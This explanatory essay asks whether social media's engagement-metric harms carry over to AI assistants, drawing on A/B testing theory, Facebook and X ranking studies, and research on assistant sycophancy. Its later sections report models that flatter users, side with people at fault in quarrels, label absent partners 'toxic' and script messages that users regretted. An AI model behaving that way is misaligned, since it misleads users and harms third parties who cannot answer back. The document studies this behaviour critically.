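# Where the Social Media Precedent Breaks Down for AI Assistants

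## What user metrics count, and four ways assistants differ from feeds

Social media companies such as Meta, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a list of other people's posts that software selects and orders for that user. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose systems that write their own answers to users' requests. The companies behind both improve their products largely by tracking what users do. Critics of social media argue that this practice raised the metrics companies tracked but harmed things the metrics didn't measure, including public debate and the welfare of people who never used the apps. Many of these critics expect assistants to cause similar harm. Others think the two technologies differ too much for the precedent to be a good guide.

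Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* lists five attributes through which social media harmed society (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization) and argues that AI shares all five. The essay attributes the harm to market structure, which a new technology alone does not remove, and says that firms in this position give little weight to harm to people who do not use their products.

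The writer Dan Williams, quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, argues that social media moved influence away from experts and gatekeepers towards the beliefs and biases of the public, while large language models, the systems behind assistants, "shift influence back towards expert opinion". If he is right, someone who extrapolates from feeds to assistants will get the direction of the effect wrong. His claim and the earlier one about owners' incentives can both be true, since his concerns whose views the product passes on.

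### What an A/B test leaves out

A user-side metric is a number that a company computes from its users' behaviour or ratings, such as clicks, thumbs-up, trust scores, or retention (the share of users who come back). Companies use these metrics to choose between two versions of a product, usually through an A/B test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) describes how a company randomly assigns users, as they arrive, to a group that gets the new feature or a group that does not, keeps them in the same group throughout, and compares the metric between the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feature.

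Before launching a new ChatGPT model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The method works well for the people in the sample. Suppose a change gives 100 users a gain of 1 unit each and 20 outsiders a loss of 10 units each. A test that includes only the users scores the change at +100, but the outsiders lose 200, so the true total is −100. In general, if *n* users gain *g* each and *m* outsiders lose *c* each, the test measures *ng* while the true total is *ng* − *mc*, so the test has the wrong sign whenever *mc* is larger than *ng*. Adding more users makes the estimate of their gain more precise but still leaves out the outsiders' loss.

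The example also assumes that the company can measure exactly how much each user gains. The problem is therefore separate from the familiar complaint that clicks are a poor measure of what people want. A company that replaced clicks with a perfect measure of user satisfaction would still record +100.

The problem mostly remains even when nearly everyone is a user. A third party is anyone affected by a system's output or action who is not the user in that interaction, and that person may well have an account. Suppose a test has 100 users on the new version and 100 on the old one. The 20 harmed people may be among those 200 users, in which case the metric counts their losses in full, but the difference the company measures between the versions depends on how many of the 20 are in each group.

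| Where the 20 harmed people are | New version, average per user | Old version, average per user | Difference the test reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the test | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ten in each group | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| All on the old version | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| All on the new version | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The true total is −100 in every row. In the third row, the harm makes the new version look better because it lowers the results of the comparison group. This violates the "stable unit treatment value assumption", which *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) identifies as critical to standard A/B testing. Under that assumption, each person responds only to the version they received, never to what anyone else received. The company would see a warning only in the last row. To create that situation on purpose, it has to know beforehand who affects whom and keep those people in the same group.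 A social network at least has a map of friendships, but the maker of an assistant has no such map of the landlords, colleagues and strangers its users write to.

People who run these tests know about the gap. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) acknowledges that recommender systems are often chosen only by their effects on direct users, such as newsfeed viewers or recruiters searching for candidates. Less popular creators and some jobseekers can lose exposure as a result, an indirect effect which the paper describes as hard to measure in an online test.

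Real data have shown a reversal of sign like the one in the example, though the method was different. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) estimated what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students, and found a positive value on the standard measure but a negative one after counting the effect on non-users. According to the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, the researchers asked more than 1,000 US students, with real money at stake, what payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the respondent's university, including the respondent's own. The average user would pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram, and students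 without an account would pay $67 and $39. Map apps had a clearly positive value on both questions, which suggests that the wording did not create the result.

The students couldn't be sure the mass deactivation would happen (for Instagram, they put the chance at about 45%), and college students are an unusual population for these two apps. The most common reason users gave for staying was the fear of missing out. Users have no circle of friends inside an assistant, so this harm may carry over weakly or not at all.

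Outside research on social media has a related limitation. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) points out that in the typical published trial, one person quits while her friends stay on. The critics' claim is about mass adoption, which can change the surroundings even of a teenager who abstains. A small effect in such a trial is therefore compatible with a large effect from mass adoption.

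These are all harms outside user metrics, meaning harms to third parties or to society that leave user-side metrics unchanged or improve them.

### Selecting posts and writing answers

A feed begins with posts that people have written. The software gathers a set of candidates and predicts how the user will engage with each one, based roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts. It ranks the candidates by predicted score (the next section covers the formulas), shows the top ones and records the reaction. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, data trains the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see shapes their next behaviour. This account is simplified, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the finding that no actual platform optimises for engagement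 alone.

An assistant writes its responses instead of choosing from a stock of posts. Its developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. OpenAI describes two further steps. It fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI states how its models should behave. The ratings can come from people or other AI systems.

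Developers can use user metrics in this process as one of several reward signals during training, and in A/B tests to decide whether to release a finished model. OpenAI did both with an April 2025 ChatGPT update. The A/B tests looked good, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. So an assistant's developer has more opportunities than a feed's operator to consider something other than user reaction, but may still base the decision on it.

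Assistants also differ from feeds in who writes the content. When a cruel post appears in a feed, a person wrote it and the platform spread it. When an assistant writes something cruel, a user may have asked for it, but the developer's own product wrote the words.

### The argument from social media, in four premises

The case against feeds, in the form that people carry over to assistants, runs like this:

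1. Narrow metric: the company judges its product by a few numbers computed from users.
2. Strong optimisation: it tunes the product hard, and continually, to raise those numbers.
3. Uncounted losses: some of the changes that raise the numbers cost third parties or society something that the numbers do not include.
4. Slow correction: law, research and public pressure take years to catch up.

If all four hold, losses accumulate while every test shows an improvement. Lerman's paper defends something close to the first three. She argues that systems trained on observable behaviour favour quick, emotional reactions because these are the easiest to predict, and that feedback loops then amplify them. Across millions of people, she argues, this produces polarization and hostility between groups, however accurate each individual prediction was. Part of her complaint concerns users' own reflective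 interests, not harm to outsiders.

The premise about uncounted losses is also the least settled of the four as a claim about social media itself. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) calls the research on causal effects still inconclusive, and adds that randomised trials rest on assumptions that may often fail for society-wide outcomes. The critics therefore lack proof, but a trial that finds no effect does not refute them.

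The evidence for slow correction is stronger. The University of Cambridge, reporting on a paper by Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias in *Science*, describes a cycle in which firms leave safety research to outside scientists but withhold the data, so the evidence arrives late and governments hesitate to act without it. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS), concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies were largely ineffective. But it also counts 16 US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, which is fast compared with the response to social media. Those laws deal overwhelmingly with risks to the user, such as dependence, self-harm and delusion. Correction may therefore have sped up for users, whom the metrics at least sample, but much less for everyone else.

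Assistants differ from feeds in four ways that bear on this argument, and each puts pressure on a different premise.

A company funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, whereas one funded by subscriptions needs users to find the product worth its price. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got done what they came for, and hopes that people it helps will subscribe. It also says that the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Renewal and return may well be better metrics for the user, but they still measure only what users do. Someone who gets an assistant to write convincing fake reviews running down a competitor's shop has every reason to renew, and these metrics don't count the harm to the competitor. Miranda Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta, adds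 in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that companies without advertising still want to tie users to their product, and that having it remember users' lives is a good way to do so.

A published model specification can include a rule that the model consider people who give no feedback, and a reward signal based on that specification can counteract strong optimisation for user approval during training. Training a feed on clicks includes no such signal. The signal's effect depends on its weight relative to the other signals, which outsiders cannot determine from the published specification.

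Conversations with assistants are usually private, which changes the losses that user metrics miss. An answer ordinarily reaches one person, so an outrageous line can't spread through a crowd, and the assistant isn't promoting strangers' posts to millions. *LLMs Are Not Like Social Media*, a short personal essay by Szczesny, contrasts broadcast and performance on social media with one-to-one exchange with an assistant. The user can still harm other people after the chat. Privacy also slows correction because it makes problems harder to study. Bogen notes that researchers already struggle to get data from platforms where much of the content is public. Chats that feel confidential will be even harder to study.

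The last difference is that agents act on outsiders directly. Agents are assistants that take actions such as sending messages, buying things or running code with little supervision at each step. If anything, this makes the uncounted losses worse, since the harm no longer needs a human to carry it out. But it weakens the premise that correction is slow. An outsider whose files an agent has deleted knows that something happened and roughly when, and there may be a log, whereas a gradual coarsening of politics is harder to notice and date. This advantage disappears when outsiders never learn that they were dealing with an agent, or never learn that they got a worse deal than they might have.

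### Shrink, grow or change in kind

Moving from feeds to assistants can have three results for any particular harm that user metrics don't count. The first two are that the harm shrinks or grows. In both, the same sort of victim is hurt by the same route, but the number of people affected or the loss to each changes. In the worked example, if the 20 outsiders had each lost 4 units, the harm would have shrunk to 80 units, and the change would have been worth making on balance. If 40 outsiders had each lost 10 units, the harm would have doubled.

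The third possibility is that the harm changes in kind, meaning that it has a different victim, reaches the victim by a different causal path, or comes to light in a different way. For example, a feed might spread a false rumour about a woman to thousands of people, while an assistant might help one man write a persuasive false complaint about her to her employer. The victim is the same, but the harm reaches her by a different path, and she may learn of it differently or not at all.

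A different kind of harm can be larger or smaller than the one it replaced, but comparing their sizes requires a common unit, like the invented units in the example. Nobody has such a unit for most real harms.

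## Feed ranking on Facebook and X

On the major platforms, the score that ranks posts in a user's feed is at its core a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(reshare) + …

P(like) is the probability that this user will like this post, and the weight *w*₁ sets how much a like counts. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights.

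X (2026) gives this formula in the documentation for the code behind its "For You" feed. Its model predicts 15 actions the reader might take, including replying, reposting, lingering on a post and blocking its author. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so the score measures more than attention. A post that insults a group loses points if the reader is likely to report it and gains points if the reader is likely to enjoy and repost it. The reaction of the people it insults doesn't affect the post's score for that reader.

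The weights can be very unequal. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (Messing, 2023) reports that in a file from the company's earlier code release, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so one reply was worth 54 likes. Messing cautions that nobody can work out what the system does from such a file without the trained model and the data.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

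In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. In early 2018, Facebook responded by launching a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of favouring friends and family over media and brands. Metz reports the weights in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, drawing on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment or reshare, roughly one with five or more different words, was worth 30. Facebook set these weights using a survey of more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful, and experiments on how extra likes and comments affected the number of posts people went on to write.

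Suppose a user could see either a graduation photo or an angry accusation against a political party, posted by two equally close friends. The weights below are Facebook's and the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.200 | 4% | 0.040 |
| Emoji ("love" or "angry") | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.300 |
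| Plain reshare | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.150 | 2% | 0.600 |
| Total | | | 0.475 | | 1.040 |

The angry post scores more than twice as high as the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo and the photo has more expected reactions in total (0.23 against 0.14). Facebook also multiplied scores by a number for how close the people involved were, for example 0.3 for strangers. If a stranger had written the angry post, its score would fall to 0.312 and the photo would come first. The multiplier favoured posts from friends, but it was the same for a friend's photo and a friend's angry post.

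Facebook later cut the weight of emoji reactions from 5 in 2017 to 4 in 2018 and 1.5 in 2020 (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). In September 2020 it set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights that year, but the company dropped the plan to apply them worldwide.

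In response to the press coverage, Reason pointed out that "love" also counted for more than a like, and that people clicked it about 25 times as often as "angry". This fairly corrects the idea that the emoji weight mainly promoted rage, but a weight that mostly lifts pleasant posts can still lift the worst ones too. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence. Users' activity did not change, so the company had gained nothing measurable from the harm.

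In the worked example, setting the angry emoji's weight to zero leaves the angry post with 0.740 points, still well ahead of the photo, because most of its score comes from comments. Facebook also cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that divisive posts reliably get comments. He thinks the fix may well have backfired, though the leaked documents don't settle whether it did.

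Other fixes did reduce engagement. In early 2021, Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed these posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### Three studies of X

Leaked documents show how a company ranked posts and what its staff feared. They are weaker evidence of how ranking affected readers, because much else changed for Facebook's users in the same years. Outside researchers have run three studies with proper comparison groups, all on X or on Twitter just before it was renamed.

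In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked whether Twitter's ranking picked out hostile posts. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the sets and asked the user about every tweet. The chronological set served as a baseline, since a person who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system.

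The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the opposing political group, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18.

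The obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want, and the researchers simulated this by picking the ten tweets that each user rated highest. Hostility fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as under engagement ranking, so the change did little for the people whom the user already disliked. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement ranking, so a platform with more posts to draw on might do better. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility.

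Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, tested whether such tweets change how people feel about their opponents in general. Affective polarization means hostility towards the other party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. The researchers had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

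After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension altered them for seven days in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The other added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

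Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The two experiments changed the feed in opposite directions and got opposite results, which gives the findings some support. It is unknown how long the effect lasts. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that it might fade or compound.

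Neither change to the feed had a statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reshares. An A/B test of this size that measured only those metrics would not have distinguished a feed that warmed people towards their opponents from one that didn't. But a platform's test would have far more users and might have detected a difference. The reshare rate was 1.07% with extra hostile posts and 0.52% without them. In a sample of 529, that gap could be chance, but it would be large if real.

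*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's actual ranking instead of a modified feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

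Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Users who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off did not change political attitudes, and the 0.06 standard deviation fall in engagement was not statistically significant.

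A shift to the right is not in itself a harm, and its direction may owe more to X, its users and its owner than to engagement ranking in general. But the change that improved engagement metrics also shifted opinions, which those metrics did not measure, and that finding does carry over.

The study is also the most direct test of critics' claim that X's ranking makes people hate the other party, and it found no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization from switching the algorithm either on or off. This does not contradict the browser-extension experiment, which removed nine in ten of the most hostile posts, a far more targeted change than moving between two of X's own feeds.

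### The null results from Meta

Academics worked with Meta to run the largest experiments on the question, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content users saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these experiments, like the second half of their own, measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off. On their account, people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and Meta's participants kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Data from Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment support this explanation. Users who had switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds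 would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched.

A weakness of this explanation is that the users for whom the researchers switched the algorithm on had earlier chosen the chronological feed over X's default, so they may differ from other users in ways that no survey captured. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part. Researchers could test the explanation well by switching ranking on for people on another platform who had never used a ranked feed, but this is hard to arrange now that nearly everyone has used one.

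Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiments left out how ranking can change what authors write. A participant who moves to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the ranking favours, and so does everyone in the comparison group. This is the same problem as when a harmed bystander appears in both arms of an A/B test. Piccardi and colleagues add that switching to a chronological feed has a more diffuse effect than targeting hostile posts directly, which makes mixed results more likely.

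A simpler reading is that the effect on Meta's platforms was small or absent. X draws people who want to talk about politics, so a result from X in 2023 may not apply to Instagram in 2020. None of the experiments rules out this reading.

The evidence supports the critics on two points. On Twitter, engagement ranking selected more hostile political posts than a chronological feed did for the same user following the same accounts. On X, seeing more of these posts made people colder towards the other party, at least for some days. It is therefore reasonable to say that engagement ranking can raise hostility. It remains disputed how much of the growth in polarization across whole countries comes from feeds, and trials that change one person's feed at a time are poorly suited to settling this.

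### Authors and reshares

The best evidence that ranking changes what authors write comes from Facebook's internal files. Metz describes a note from April 2019 in which European political parties complained that the 2018 ranking change had made politics worse. The parties said they published far more negative posts because engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had collapsed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a motive to blame Facebook. If the accounts are accurate, though, the change also harmed voters who had never used Facebook, because they were exposed to the same campaign.

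News publishers faced similar incentives. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned in a memo that some publishers would choose profit over their audience's wellbeing.

Resharing raises the stakes of this competition because it turns small advantages into large ones. Suppose each person who sees a post passes it on, on average, to *r* further people. Each initial viewer then leads to a total audience of

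1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.90 the total is 10 people, and at *r* = 0.95 it is 20. A better position in the feed means that more people notice each reshare, which raises *r*, so an improvement of about 6% doubles the audience. Demotion works the same way in reverse, though not smoothly. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan found that making users 10% less likely to see a post barely reduced its reach, while making them 20% less likely cut it tenfold.

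Few posts go viral. Narayanan cites a finding that fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets get 1,000 retweets. He suspects that most creators still get most of their engagement from a handful of viral posts, so creators who want an audience have good reason to keep trying for another.

Twitter also had retweets before 2016, when its feed was still chronological, so comparing ranked and chronological feeds measures little of what resharing itself contributes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that studied reshares directly and found that they amplified political news without detectably changing beliefs. Like the other Meta experiments, it did not measure how removing reshares for everyone would affect what authors write, because it removed them from only some people's feeds and authors were still writing for everyone else's.

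The precedent therefore depends on a narrow metric, many people competing for the same readers, and a way for one reader's reaction to put a post in front of others. A private chat with an assistant normally lacks the last two, but both are present again when the user posts the assistant's answer on X.

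## Private advice about a quarrel with someone else

A conversation with an assistant has no audience, but it can still affect other people. When a man asks an assistant whether he was right to shout at his sister, she can't hear the conversation or correct his account of it. If the assistant tells him he was right when he wasn't, he may never apologise, leaving her worse off.

The risk comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw its ChatGPT update in April 2025. People have mostly worried about harm to users, especially those whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, but users often ask about someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship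 advice.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Science*, gave 11 models three sets of prompts and calculated an endorsement rate for each model:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The rates below exclude answers that took no explicit stance on what the user had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans had approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had faulted the poster in every one, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

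The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be the average of three percentage-point differences (48, 51 and 47), since the human rate for the second was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models approved in about 87% of the general advice cases where they took a stance.

In one exchange that The Decoder describes, a user asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. This advice is bad for the park's other visitors.

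The 51% figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told the models to answer these posts with only "at fault" or "not at fault". A model answering at random would have scored 50%. The general advice questions are better evidence that models lean towards the user, because humans had answered the same questions. Even there, the typical model took an explicit stance on only 885 of the 3,027, though the preprint reports the same pattern when implicit approval is counted too. Whether the model was flattering or guessing matters little to the other person in the quarrel, because in about half of the posts it backed someone whom a crowd of strangers had judged to be in the wrong.

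The human answers came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. Someone without an assistant might have asked a friend instead, who would also have heard only one side and had a reason to be kind. If friends approve more often than strangers do, assistants add less to the problem than these comparisons suggest.

The models are also old by now. The researchers tested systems such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025.

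### What the advice does to the other person

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether such answers change what people do about a quarrel. They registered their analysis plans in advance.

Two of the experiments used vignettes. Participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit in which the crowd had faulted the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the crowd, and then wrote a message to the other person. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, putting things right or changing their own behaviour. One experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither variation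 significantly affected willingness to repair the relationship.

In the remaining experiment, each participant recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how the approving version compared with the disapproving one.

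| Participants' ratings | Vignettes, tone varied (804 people) | Vignettes, supposed author varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the advice | +9% | about +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the approving version more. In the live chats, they rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

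This harm falls strictly outside user metrics, because participants rated the approving replies higher on quality, trust and intention to return, even though those replies left the other person worse off. Of the participants who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the messages they then wrote, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. At those rates, if 1,000 users who were in the wrong wrote such messages, approving replies would leave 250 more people without an apology or admission of fault, and the company would record a rise in satisfaction.

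In an exploratory analysis, the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which may explain how this happens.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is much less certain. The experiments compared a model that always approves with one that always disapproves, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge having no neutral condition, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. If that is right, an assistant that tries to stay out of a quarrel may still support whoever is telling the story.

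In the live chats, nobody had judged who was in the wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. A model that persuades a mistreated person to apologise also does harm, so the 10% fall in willingness to repair is a loss to the other person only where the user owed them something. The vignettes avoid this problem to the extent that Reddit's verdicts are fair. Those verdicts reflect the norms of one online community, though the researchers got similar results when they used paid crowdworkers' judgments instead.

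All three experiments recorded people's stated intentions immediately after a single reply or conversation. Some participants may have apologised the next day anyway. People who receive similar advice for months might become more stubborn than any of these participants.

### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's moral judgments with the assistant's, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

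The study is about harm to users, but other people feature heavily in all three categories. The beliefs Claude risked distorting were most often about what a third party was thinking or feeling, and the moral judgments it made for users were most often about the character of someone in their lives. Claude called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" on the user's word alone, and told users to leave or block them. Some of those partners may well have been abusive, and the study had no way to check, but the people Claude described had no chance to reply.

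When Claude took over users' decisions, the decisions were most often about personal relationships, and Claude usually took them over by writing a complete script. Users asked what to say to a lover, a relative or a former partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, sometimes with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent such messages and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The messages often damaged the relationship or made the conflict worse.

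Severe cases were rare. The table gives the rates Sharma and colleagues found, with the number of cases those rates imply for the sample and for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The researchers use that volume as an illustration and consider it conservative.

| Finding | Share of conversations | In 1.5 million conversations | At 100 million a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
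| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |

These figures don't measure how many third parties were harmed. A user who comes to believe in a secret government plot may harm nobody else, and the rates for other chatbots could be quite different from Claude's. But the figures show why a rate below one in a thousand is not reassuring by itself. Cases are also more common in the conversations most likely to involve someone else. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

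The study undercounts some harm to others because an initial filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. The figures therefore exclude, for example, anyone who openly wanted help humiliating a former girlfriend. The remaining cases mostly involve people who thought they were getting honest advice.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice against their own values, which often meant they regretted it. They stayed above average when the user had adopted a distorted belief and still held it. So the ratings reflect losses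 that users recognise. A user who sends his brother a cruel message and still believes the brother deserved it has no reason to press thumbs-down.

These ratings are limited because they apply to whole conversations, only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. Still, the pattern agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which addressed the last problem through random assignment.

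Training a model directly on such ratings would reward the wrong answers, but developers usually train a preference model first. It predicts which of several answers people would prefer, and its scores serve as the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers.

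Anthropic has since tried to make Claude less sycophantic in its advice about relationships. In a study of chats from March and April 2026, whose main figures Willison (2026) reproduces, the company found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude hears "only one side of a story" and finds it harder to stay neutral when users push back. Anthropic added training data on such situations, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as the previous version, Opus 4.6.

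If the result holds, a developer can substantially reduce this harm, even though users tend to rate the more flattering answers higher. A feed's operator can also demote harmful posts, as Facebook did, but can't rewrite them. The evidence for the improvement comes only from Anthropic's own chats and classifier.

### Who can study private chats

Milli and colleagues used the feeds of 806 users to show that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile posts. A similar sample of private chats would reveal very little. Sharma and colleagues found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a researcher with 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find fewer than one case, and would have a 47% chance of finding none. Collecting 100 cases would take about 130,000 conversations.

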